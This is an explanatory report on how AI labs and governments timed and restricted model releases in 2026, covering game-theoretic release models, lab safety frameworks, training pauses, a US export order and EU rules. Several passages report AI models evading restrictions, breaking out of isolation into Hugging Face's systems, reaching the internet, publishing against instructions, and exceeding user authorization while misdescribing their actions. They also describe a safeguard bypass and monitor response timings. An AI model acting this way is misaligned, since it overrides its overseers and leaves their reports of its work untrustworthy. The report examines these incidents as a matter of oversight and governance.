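Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *The Oracle's Gambit*, apply the same idea to AI models that can find such flaws. In their three-player game, the lab moves first and chooses how many weeks a defender gets the new model before an adversary does. It can also release the model to both at once, or to neither. The defender and the adversary then race over the same software flaws.

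The defender has to find a flaw, write, test and ship a patch, and then wait for users to install it. The adversary only has to find the flaw and write an exploit, a program that takes advantage of it. Once a patch has shipped, the adversary can also study it to work out what it fixes. Each player attempts one step a week, and each attempt succeeds with a probability that depends on the player's AI model. A step with success probability p takes 1/p weeks on average.

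For example, Landolt and colleagues put the weekly chance of writing a working exploit at 0.14 with Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.26 with its stronger successor, Claude Mythos Preview. The step therefore takes about seven weeks with the older model and four with the newer. For a single flaw, ignoring the route through the patch, their rates imply these average times:

| Who has which model | Defender ships a patch | Adversary has an exploit |
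|---|---|---|
| Both have Opus 4.6 | 13.2 weeks | 11.7 weeks |
| Both have Mythos Preview | 10.2 weeks | 7.1 weeks |
| Defender has Mythos Preview, adversary has Opus 4.6 | 10.2 weeks | 11.7 weeks |

Giving both sides the better model doubles the adversary's lead from about a week and a half to three weeks, while giving it only to the defender puts the defender a week and a half ahead. Even then, patches reach only about 11% of machines each week, so full protection takes another nine weeks.

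In the full game, however, equal access did not make the defender much worse off. As both sides upgraded from GPT-4o through several models to Mythos Preview, attacks became about a quarter more frequent, but the defender's total losses fell slightly.

The lab wants to keep the defender's losses low, but it also pays a cost for every week it keeps the model from the adversary:

lab's payoff = defender's welfare − (cost per week × weeks withheld)

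For the move from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, with two flaws, the best head start was 24 weeks. Compared with immediate public release, this made attacks about a fifth less frequent and saved 3.48 units of welfare, where one unit is the damage from a week of attacks on a completely unpatched flaw. The delay itself reduced welfare by 0.05 units a week, or 1.2 in total, leaving a net gain of 2.28.

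Anthropic gave chosen partners early access to Mythos Preview, and Mozilla used it to find and fix 271 flaws in its Firefox browser before public release. That is about ten times as many as with Opus 4.6.

The direction of the result is more convincing than the figure of 168 days. With one flaw instead of two, the best head start was about 12 weeks, and with more than three flaws the game becomes too large to solve. Landolt and colleagues also had no data on what delay costs a lab. They picked a cost from the range in which a limited head start is the best policy, so immediate release was unlikely to come out best at that setting.

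The success rates are also estimates rather than measurements. They come from five simulated experts, all personas of OpenAI's GPT-5.1, which read benchmark results and system cards. Landolt and colleagues varied the rates within the range of the experts' disagreement, and a head start remained the best choice in 80 to 95% of trials. But personas of a single model may share the same mistakes, which would make the true uncertainty larger.

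The game also assumes that the adversary stays a full generation behind until the head start ends. In practice, somebody could leak access, or a rival could release an equally capable model. If a rival did so after ten weeks, the lab would lose 0.7 units over the remaining 14 weeks without protecting anybody. Landolt and colleagues leave competition between labs to future work.

Their single defender represents thousands of organizations, most of which would not get early access. A hospital that runs old software benefits only if its supplier is in the program and the hospital then installs the patch. The approach also depends on having something to patch. A head start with a model that helps design pathogens would help vaccine makers much less, because they need far longer than a few months to protect a population.

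### Slowing release and slowing development

A laboratory may use a model internally while withholding it from the public. Suppose again that a laboratory's best model improves by 12 points a year. If the laboratory delays every release by an extra six months, its customers fall six points further behind its best model, but its staff keep getting stronger models. If it instead halves the speed of development, after a year even its staff have a model six points weaker than they would have had.

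The two policies address different dangers. Delaying release limits misuse by outsiders and gives testers more time, but it does little about a model that misbehaves while doing research for its developer, or about a company that uses strong private models to build stronger ones. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* reflects this distinction. A model that reaches the High level must have adequate safeguards before the company deploys it, while a model that reaches the Critical level must have them during development, even if the company does not plan to release it.

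Internal use has risks of its own. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that could work alone for very long periods. The company gave a limited number of staff access under monitoring, and the model kept looking for ways around restrictions where earlier models would have given up. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, improved the training and added a monitor that follows a whole sequence of actions, since each step can look harmless on its own. It then restored limited access.

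This was a success for iterative deployment, as OpenAI says, but the public did not have the model. A company can evidently learn a good deal from real use by its own employees. But employees are a narrow group, and their use would reveal little about how teenagers or lonely people use a voice assistant.

The episode also shows that a model kept internal can still have effects outside the company. The model once published a research result on a public website against its instructions. OpenAI quickly withdrew the post, but others had already seen the method and used it in their own work, so the leak, though harmless, could not be undone.

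Mills reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (2026) that by November 2026, staff at the two companies were debating whether to keep future frontier models internal or stop training them altogether. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". One researcher whom Field and colleagues interviewed also saw a risk in outsiders having less information about internal-only models.

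Anthropic has since adopted measures of both kinds. It paused the general release of new advanced models, according to Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026). The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reported that the company will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones. Only this waiting period directly slows development.

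### A limit on danger and a limit on delay

Slower development has a downside too, because a rival may catch up. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, asks whether a regulator can promise both that the monthly risk of people permanently losing control of AI will stay below a ceiling and that no advance will arrive more than a year late.

In Gan's model, a laboratory divides its computing power among customers, research on stronger models and safety research. The danger at any moment is

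hazard = (h + k × v) × e^(−S)

Here h is the danger of running the current model for a month, k is the danger of each unit of new capability, v is the speed at which capability grows, and S is the stock of safety knowledge. The hazard halves each time S rises by about 0.69.

Going slowly does not by itself reduce the danger. The laboratory still takes every step, so the k part adds up to the same total, and the laboratory spends more months running dangerous models. Delay helps mainly by giving safety research time to increase S. In one scenario where safety research achieved nothing, limits on research computing that stretched development from 18 months to 30 raised the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points.

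Gan takes most of the scenario's numbers from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. At full speed, it takes 18 months to get from AI that fully automates programming to AI that outperforms top experts at nearly everything, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Before any protection, the final model's hazard is 57 times the ceiling, so safety research has to halve it almost six times. With all computing power devoted to safety, each halving takes 2.9 months, for a total of about 17 months. The regulator has 30 months, 18 plus the permitted year of delay. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as the scenario assumes, no policy can stay within both the hazard ceiling and the one-year limit on delay.

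Gan then constructs a policy that comes close to this limit. The laboratory spends the first year entirely on safety research. Its computing power quadruples during that year, so it can then repeat the original development path with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and use the rest for safety. The policy keeps both promises if safety research is at least 69% as productive as assumed. At that level, the chance of catastrophe is 8% instead of 75%. Customers get no service for 30 months and lose 13% of the value they would have received over five years.

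If the regulator had enough evidence to be sure that safety research was at least as productive as assumed, seven and a half months of initial research would suffice, and customers' loss would fall to 4.1%.

The percentages depend on judgment. Surveys of AI researchers, for instance, report medians of 5 to 10% for the risk, far below 75%. Gan finds that lower figures leave the productivity requirements unchanged, provided the ceiling falls in proportion. The result depends more on whether early safety research still works on later models. If half of that knowledge is lost, the policy needs safety research to be more productive than the scenario assumes. Gan also assumes that laboratories comply and that the rival's progress is fixed.

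In Gan's equation, the hazard of losing control depends on the laboratory's best model, whether or not customers can use it. Withholding a release therefore reduces that hazard only if the laboratory moves the computing power it would have used for customers into safety research. The equation leaves out misuse by customers, which is the main reason to delay a release.

### Where the disagreement lies

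People who argue about early release often have different products in mind. They would agree more often if they took a particular release and first settled whether its harms are reversible, whether use would reveal problems that tests miss, and whether rivals would wait.

A faster version of a model that is already public is a fairly easy case because it adds few new abilities and the company can switch it off. Real use would also show how people cope when the model acts faster than they can supervise it, which tests usually don't show. Starting with a few customers and expanding over several weeks seems safer than a worldwide launch or a long hold. A voice mode is similar in most respects, but its developer should follow some early users for months because dependence may develop slowly.

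The answers are nearly the opposite for a model that could help someone build a biological weapon. A single success could be irreversible, and public use would be a poor way to learn about the danger because a competent attacker would try to look like an ordinary scientist. The case for restricting such a model is strong even if tests have found only hints of the ability.

Whether rivals will wait is the hardest of these questions to answer in advance. If a competitor is three months behind, a company that holds back alone delays the danger by about three months. That delay can help a lot, but only if defenders use the time, for instance to repair software. Gan's scenario assumes a foreign rival would need about a year to catch up with a leader that stopped, but domestic competitors may be much closer.

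Companies can also try to change which approach is safer by proposing common rules. These would reduce the commercial disadvantage of waiting, at least among the companies they cover. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposes shared safety standards, and Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposes principles for legislation.

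## How have developers changed the way they time releases?

In April 2025, OpenAI gave itself more freedom to release a dangerous model if a rival did so first. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause if it could not make its models safe enough. But both companies held models back later in 2026, and OpenAI repeatedly interrupted training.

### Looser promises

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework normally requires strong safeguards before the company deploys a model that reaches the High risk level. On 15 April 2025 OpenAI added an exception. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) allows the company to adjust its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that this had happened and judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm. It would also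 have to announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

Fortune (2025) reported that critics singled out this clause. One weakness is that OpenAI judges the overall risk itself, and a more reckless rival makes the condition easier to meet. If anyone can already get help with a cyberattack from an unguarded model, releasing another poorly guarded model adds less risk. This is also the best argument for the clause, since holding a model back protects few people once an equally dangerous one is freely available.

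The same update prepared OpenAI to release models more often. Reasoning methods let the company improve a model without a long new training run, so it built automated tests that could keep up with more frequent releases. Experts would still do occasional "deep dives" to check that these tests measured the right things.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, consisted of if-then commitments. For example, if a model became able to help people make biological weapons, Anthropic would need stricter safeguards, and it would pause training and deployment if it could not provide them. On 24 February 2026, the company removed the promise to pause. Anthropic (2026) explained that governments had acted slowly and that one company might be unable to build the strongest safeguards alone. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) adds that if a careful developer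 paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

Frequent releases made it harder for Anthropic to judge the biological risk of its models. The models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that it was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous, partly because such studies take so long that stronger models are available by the time they end.

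The old promise was also weaker than it looked. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, point to an escape clause in a footnote. In 2023 the clause applied only in an "extreme emergency", but a later version let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival was about to pass the same danger threshold without equivalent safeguards. Holden Karnofsky, who led the 2026 rewrite, acknowledged in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that people could easily have thought the company had bound itself to pause, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression.

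Williams and Freund, writing for the research organization GovAI, at first disliked the change but came to see it more favorably. They reasoned that Anthropic could have kept the promise and fallen behind, kept it and used the escape clause, or dropped it openly, and that the last option was best. But they also saw a drawback, because a pause would have credibly warned the public, and a report that the risk is unacceptable will not get the same reaction if the company carries on.

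Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving a model that could automate or dramatically speed up AI research:

- Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- Every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that strong argument. Anthropic will then delay until its own protections are at least as good.

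These are the situations in which waiting costs Anthropic least. If one careless competitor is close behind, neither promise applies.

### Delays in 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI held back models or interrupted work on at least six occasions:

| Date | Decision | Main reason | Length | What it delayed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | Anthropic gives Claude Mythos Preview only to chosen partners | Ability to carry out cyberattacks | No fixed end | Release |
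| Summer | OpenAI stops research runs that could execute code or reach the internet | Its models broke into another company's systems | Varied by project | Development |
| August | OpenAI pauses reinforcement learning on models meant for release | The break-in and Astra's cyber abilities | Two weeks | Development, and so later releases |
| August | OpenAI puts its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold | Need for more evidence of safe behavior | No end date given | Development |
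| September | OpenAI stops training and evaluating its most capable models | A research model gained limited internet access | 11 days | Development |
| September | OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor results in tests of behavior | Replaced by GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November | Release |

Anthropic made its decision on Mythos Preview six weeks after rewriting its policy, but the new policy did not require that decision. The policy has thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings and automated research, but none for cyberattacks. Williams and Freund noted that Anthropic had removed its earlier references to cyberattacks. On 2 April the company had clarified that it might pause development or deployment in cases its written commitments did not cover. Anthropic's caution is reassuring about that model, but because it went beyond the policy, outsiders have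 little basis for predicting the next decision.

#### OpenAI's pauses in training

OpenAI's pauses began after a security failure during internal tests of its models' cyber abilities. The models got past the controls meant to isolate them and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They were running with reduced safeguards, but nobody had told them to target Hugging Face, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. OpenAI immediately stopped the riskiest research runs, then decided project by project which could safely resume.

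OpenAI announced the two August measures on the 18th in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), citing the break-in and early signs that its upcoming model Astra might be at the Critical level for cyberattacks. It was less direct with reporters. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), the company told them that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", but that the incident had underscored the urgency.

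OpenAI used the time partly to extend its monitoring. Chief scientist Jakub Pachocki told reporters that nobody had been monitoring the model that escaped, because the company had underestimated what it could do. OpenAI estimates that the new system uses about 20% as much computation as the inference it monitors. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) overstates this as "a fifth of the machine". If monitored work accounted for half of all OpenAI's computation, the system would add about 10% to the total.

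Astra reached customers quickly. OpenAI concluded on 7 August that the model might be Critical, confirmed this on 1 September in *Path to Astra*, and gave a limited set of organizations access on 3 September, 27 days after the first finding. Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI was supposed to halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards. It had expected to update the framework before any model reached that level, but in August it was still planning the update. Some Astra training and testing continued that month under the strictest security controls, while much of the other work on the model stayed paused.

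OpenAI's training pause lasted from 20 September to 1 October, and the company has described it as commercially costly, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). Customers would hardly have noticed, because a developer can still release finished models while training is paused. OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and Luna on 22 September and GPT-6.1 Sol on 29 September. Any effect on customers comes later, when the next model arrives late, and the effect of an 11-day pause is hard to separate from other influences on a release date.

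#### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October but had shelved it by 29 September, when *OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries* (Hale, 2026) covered the decision. The reported concerns were whether the model stayed within what a user had authorized and whether it described its actions accurately. For example, an AI agent asked to tidy a folder would fail on both counts if it also deleted files elsewhere and then said it had only tidied the folder.

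Scientists quoted in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* mostly welcomed the halt. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, compared it to a carmaker holding back a car whose brakes sometimes fail. Baronchelli wanted companies to slow deployment while such risks remained but continue the research needed to understand them. Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford objected that the choice should not depend only on a company's voluntary process. Denis Newman-Griffis of the University of Sheffield wanted governments to set enforceable limits and thought talk of slowing down was a distraction.

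GPT-6.2 Astra came out on 17 November, about seven weeks after news of the halt. Customers waited two and a half to seven weeks longer for a new Astra than they would have if it had come out in October as planned. The smaller GPT-6.1 Terra still came out on 26 October, so the delay applied to OpenAI's strongest line of models, and its overall release schedule stayed fairly full.

Seven weeks is enough time to retrain a model's behavior and repeat the tests. But Barez warned that training a model to do better on the tests that revealed a problem does not necessarily fix the cause. The most useful evidence about GPT-6.2 Astra would therefore come from tasks that OpenAI did not use while correcting the fault.

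### Reviews before each stage

OpenAI has since tried to make such decisions more routine. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a "safety case", an evidence-based argument about risk of the kind used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI called this standard aspirational.

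In November OpenAI described separate controls for research, internal use and public release, with a review before a model moves from one stage to the next. A model in research trains without an internet connection. The system automatically stops the job if monitoring finds that the model has reached the internet, and OpenAI can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

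These reviews can slow both development and release. If a model fails the review before staff use, OpenAI's researchers can't use it to help build the next one until the problem is fixed. If it fails the review before release, staff may keep using it while customers wait for the fix.

Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, supports this approach. She says pacing means laboratories take "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, by choice or because they have to, and doesn't require a fixed delay. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), which reported her comments after the August pause, cautioned that market pressure would affect how long such efforts lasted. It also listed several senior safety staff who had recently left OpenAI.

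Outside reviewers could make it harder for a company to lower its standards under that pressure. In November, assessors from four organizations, including METR and Apollo Research, began working on OpenAI's premises to examine its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes the arrangement, including procedures for disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. OpenAI described its three-stage system the day after it released GPT-6.2 Astra, so there is little record yet of how much time the reviews add.

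### The pacing proposals

Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that by September Pachocki hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until companies agreed on shared safety standards. Pachocki also gave the need for defenses against dangerous AI as a reason to keep training stronger models quickly. Kahn considered this argument circular because it relies on more powerful AI to address the dangers of powerful AI.

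Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in November that when a company has a much stronger model, it should wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next. This would slow development but would not by itself stop the company from selling the model in the meantime. The wait would be four to six times as long as the 14 days Anthropic has adopted.

Later that month, Altman and OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human abilities. Before going beyond a limit, a company would have to show that its safeguards were adequate, and the limits would rise as confidence in safety grew. OpenAI wants the first check to cover how well people can monitor a model, but it has not specified where the threshold should be or how a company would pass. This proposal also concerns development, because it would apply before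 a company built the more capable model, and customers would then wait longer for the next advance.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would shape the rules to suit themselves. The criticism has some merit, since large companies can afford lawyers and inspections more easily than startups can. It is less convincing for the waiting period, which would apply to whichever company had just built a much stronger model and would give slower rivals time to catch up.

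### Do written policies say how often to test?

Companies' safety frameworks are the natural place for a testing schedule. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 frameworks on 65 criteria drawn largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The median score for safeguards and continued monitoring was 21%.

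Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development, so outsiders could seldom tell what a company would do or, afterwards, whether it had kept its word. The scores are low partly because AI companies have had only a few years to develop practices that other industries built up over decades. But a company that adopted the best practices already in use among the 12 would score 54%. The scores also measure what companies wrote down, and a company can do more than that, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview.

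OpenAI and Anthropic both state in writing when they will test, but they tie the timing to different events. OpenAI runs its automated tests before deploying each frontier model. It also tests when a change, such as a significant new feature, means an earlier safety report no longer applies. More frequent releases therefore lead to more frequent testing. OpenAI's framework sets no minimum number of days for the tests.

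Anthropic used to set a maximum interval between comprehensive assessments of a model. Until October 2024, it had to do one after at most three months of improvements. It then extended the limit to six months, but required an earlier assessment if "effective compute", which combines computing power with better algorithms, had grown fourfold. The company said the three-month limit had pushed teams to test often when they should have been testing thoroughly and improving their methods.

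Since February 2026 Anthropic has instead published a Risk Report every three to six months. At its 2026 pace of about one flagship every 29 days, it can release three to six flagships between reports. At its 2024 pace, it would have released only one or two in six months. Anthropic still publishes a system card for each new model, and it adds a risk analysis of any new model that is significantly more capable than those it has already assessed. However, six releases might together add a lot of capability without triggering this analysis if each adds too little to count as significant.

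OpenAI has a similar schedule. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that, under EU rules, the company reviews its safety reports on its most capable models at least every six months, and revises them sooner if a model's abilities change.

### Did response speed or input type matter?

For the six delays in the table, the companies cited cyber abilities, misbehavior and weak containment, not response speed or speech and image input. The clearest exception is still OpenAI's 2024 delay of GPT-4o's voice mode, which the company attributed partly to the need for real-time responses.

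The frameworks make such exceptions unlikely. OpenAI tracks abilities in three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A risk qualifies only if it could kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and if the harm would be immediate or impossible to remedy. Emotional dependence on a voice assistant develops slowly, so it would probably not qualify even if it affected millions of people. In 2025 OpenAI moved persuasion, which an expressive voice might strengthen, out of its framework and into its other policies.

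A much faster service could count as a significant new feature and so require new tests, but only if it made the existing safety report out of date. Developers often make fast models by shrinking or compressing larger ones. OpenAI also expects that such versions of a model below the High level will ordinarily need no extra safety measures, unless there is reason to think their abilities have increased significantly.

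Output speed affects how well the new safeguards work. OpenAI aims for its monitoring system to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If the alert concerns a critical security boundary, staff have up to 30 more minutes to establish that it is false before they are expected to pause the work. In that hour, a model writing continuously would produce about 194,000 tokens at GPT-5.6 Sol's standard speed of 54 tokens per second, or 2.7 million at Ultrafast's top speed. In the 35 seconds that OpenAI allows for cutting off a research model's output, a model could produce about 1,900 tokens at the standard speed and 26,000 at the faster one.

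## How have governments responded to fast and multimodal releases?

Until June 2026, American AI companies chose their own release dates. That month the US government forced two of Anthropic's models off the market and persuaded OpenAI to limit one of its own models to about 20 companies. Governments have also regulated particular kinds of input and output, such as cloned voices and recordings of faces, and have given themselves powers to act after a released model causes harm.

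### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On Tuesday, 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two products built on the same underlying model. Fable 5 was released to the public with strong safeguards, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was limited to a small number of partners for defensive cybersecurity work. That Friday afternoon, the US government ordered Anthropic to block access for all foreign nationals, including its own employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic couldn't reliably check nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone.

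The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that eight other models, including the company's small Haiku 4.5, could all produce the same demonstration. If so, the order kept very little from attackers. But Anthropic lost sales because of the order, and the government's letter gave no details of its concern, so outsiders have mostly heard Anthropic's side.

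The Commerce Department used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice telling a company it needs an export license for a particular activity. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains that the department has regularly used such letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. This was the first such letter to cover every foreigner in the world.

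Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds for the controls. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations lets officials require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.

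The law firm describes several ways the order stretched these powers. Earlier rules had covered model weights, but not the model itself. People who use a chatbot over the internet also never receive the software, and three official opinions between 2009 and 2014 had treated this kind of remote use as not being an export. A bill pending in Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the department lacked that power. A customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing among other things that the order exceeded the government's authority.

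*GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* reports that the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to roughly 100 American companies and federal agencies on 26 June. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. The classifier also flagged harmless requests more often during ordinary coding.

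### GPT-5.6 and the 20 approved companies

Two weeks after the government intervened with Anthropic, two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch.

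The limited preview began on 26 June with around 20 companies. Roytburg and Nolan (2026) report in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* that OpenAI submitted names and officials gave feedback. The limit applied to the whole model family, so it delayed even the fast, cheap Luna.

No law required OpenAI to agree. The executive order President Trump signed on 2 June set up voluntary cooperation before release and expressly disclaimed any power to create licensing or preclearance, according to Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* (2026). The order lets the government have a model for up to 30 days before the developer gives it to other trusted partners. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, and some in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order*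 (2026). Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026) reports that agencies had until 1 August to design the framework, so there was no settled procedure in June.

Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that OpenAI had thought it might need to stagger the release, but had not expected the government to approve each customer. OpenAI said this kind of process should not become the "long-term default", because it kept the best tools from users, businesses and cyber defenders. It cooperated because it thought this was the surest way to get a broad release within weeks.

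The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, then ran more tests while OpenAI's technical staff stayed in Washington to answer questions. After Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the administration had given OpenAI a green light, a White House official replied that "no such permission is required or granted". This is legally correct, but a voluntary request is hard to refuse when the same government has just taken a competitor's best model off the market.

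Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) reported the general release on 9 July. The visible delays were as follows:

| Model | Who was waiting | Period in 2026 | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | All users | 12 June to 1 July | 19 |
| Mythos 5 | About 100 US organizations | 12 to 26 June | 14 |
| GPT-5.6 | Almost everyone outside the preview | 26 June to 9 July | 13 |

The government may not have caused the entire 13-day wait. OpenAI had planned to spend two more weeks having people attack its safeguards before the full launch, so it might have waited part of that time anyway. But it had already been showing the model to officials for a month, and those talks could have delayed the preview itself. The wait was easier on customers than the Fable 5 shutdown because they could keep using GPT-5.5, while Fable 5's users lost a product they had started to build into their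 work.

### What the EU requires before release

The European Union's AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model, one that can perform many different tasks, to do three things before release: document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. The Act does not make companies wait for permission to release a model.

Providers of the most advanced models have extra duties because these models may pose "systemic risks", such as help with biological weapons, large cyberattacks or loss of human control. Under the Act, a model is presumed to be in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and the provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has passed or will pass that threshold. The provider must then evaluate the model, including through adversarial testing, reduce the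 risks it finds and protect the model from theft.

The Code of Practice turns these duties into steps. A company that signs it writes a safety framework, decides in advance what level of risk it will accept, and releases a model only if it stays within that level. The company also sends the Commission's AI Office a report on the model by the release date. If the report is late for good reason, the company can send an interim version and finish the full one within 15 business days. The code sets 20 business days as a benchmark for outside testing but doesn't require a pause of that length, so a company that starts early enough need not delay its release.

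Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories of the code. Meta declined to sign. Companies that don't sign still have to show in some other way that they comply with the Act.

These duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. The AI Office can now demand documents, examine models and order a company to reduce a risk. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains that it can also fine a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with €50 billion in turnover, the maximum would be €1.5 billion.

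#### Powers to act after release

The EU's strongest powers over AI apply to models already on the market. Asked in September about incidents involving OpenAI's agents, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that in extreme cases "we can also restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes this as the first time the Commission had publicly raised the possibility of a recall in connection with specific incidents.

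Its known actions have been milder. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with additional questions for providers of systemic-risk models. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described incidents at the laboratories as the first test of the new powers. In November, Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

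The Code of Practice also sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents. A company has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a major cybersecurity breach and ten for a death. These deadlines could shorten the time a dangerous product stays in use, though they do not delay its launch.

The US executive order also contains a measure of this kind, but it targets users. It directs the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers.

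### Rules on voices, faces and emotions

The AI Act's rules on emotion recognition may apply to a voice model that detects whether a speaker is angry or close to tears, but not to a text-only chatbot. The Act defines emotion recognition as inferring emotions or intentions from biometric data, which includes a person's voice and face but not the words they type. Since February 2025, it has banned emotion recognition systems in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons.

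A call center that uses software to score how irritated its employees sound breaks the ban. Scoring its customers the same way does not break the ban, but the call center has to tell them. Software that analyzes only transcripts falls outside the definition. ChatGPT's old chain of three models therefore carried less legal risk under this ban than a model that processes tone of voice.

The Act also distinguishes detecting how someone sounds from inferring what they feel. A voice assistant may detect that a user is whispering and lower its own voice. It is harder to say whether an assistant that comforts a crying user has inferred an emotion, but the ban does not cover home use either way.

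The EU has postponed stricter duties for emotion recognition elsewhere, and for other high-risk biometric systems, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. It did so through the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the Act, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains.

Other biometric rules already apply. The Act bans systems that use a face or voice to deduce someone's race, religion, political opinions or sexual orientation. EU data protection law also restricts the use of biometric data to identify people, and usually requires their explicit consent. OpenAI's own rules for GPT-4o's voice mode were broadly similar.

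#### Marking synthetic speech and images

Since 2 August 2026, chatbots in the EU have had to tell users that they are dealing with AI, and people who publish deepfakes have had to label them, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The first duty does not apply where it is already obvious that the user is dealing with AI, as when someone opens ChatGPT, but a voice agent that phones about a dentist's appointment has to say that it is AI. At 150 words a minute, a six-word notice takes 2.4 seconds, which is more than developers have cut from response times since 2024.

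Developers also have to put machine-readable marks in synthetic audio, images, video and text. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) explains that new systems had to comply immediately, while those on the market before 2 August had until 2 December. OpenAI's GPT-Live came out in July, so it qualified for the extra four months. Google released Gemini 4 Live on 2 December, the day the grace period ended.

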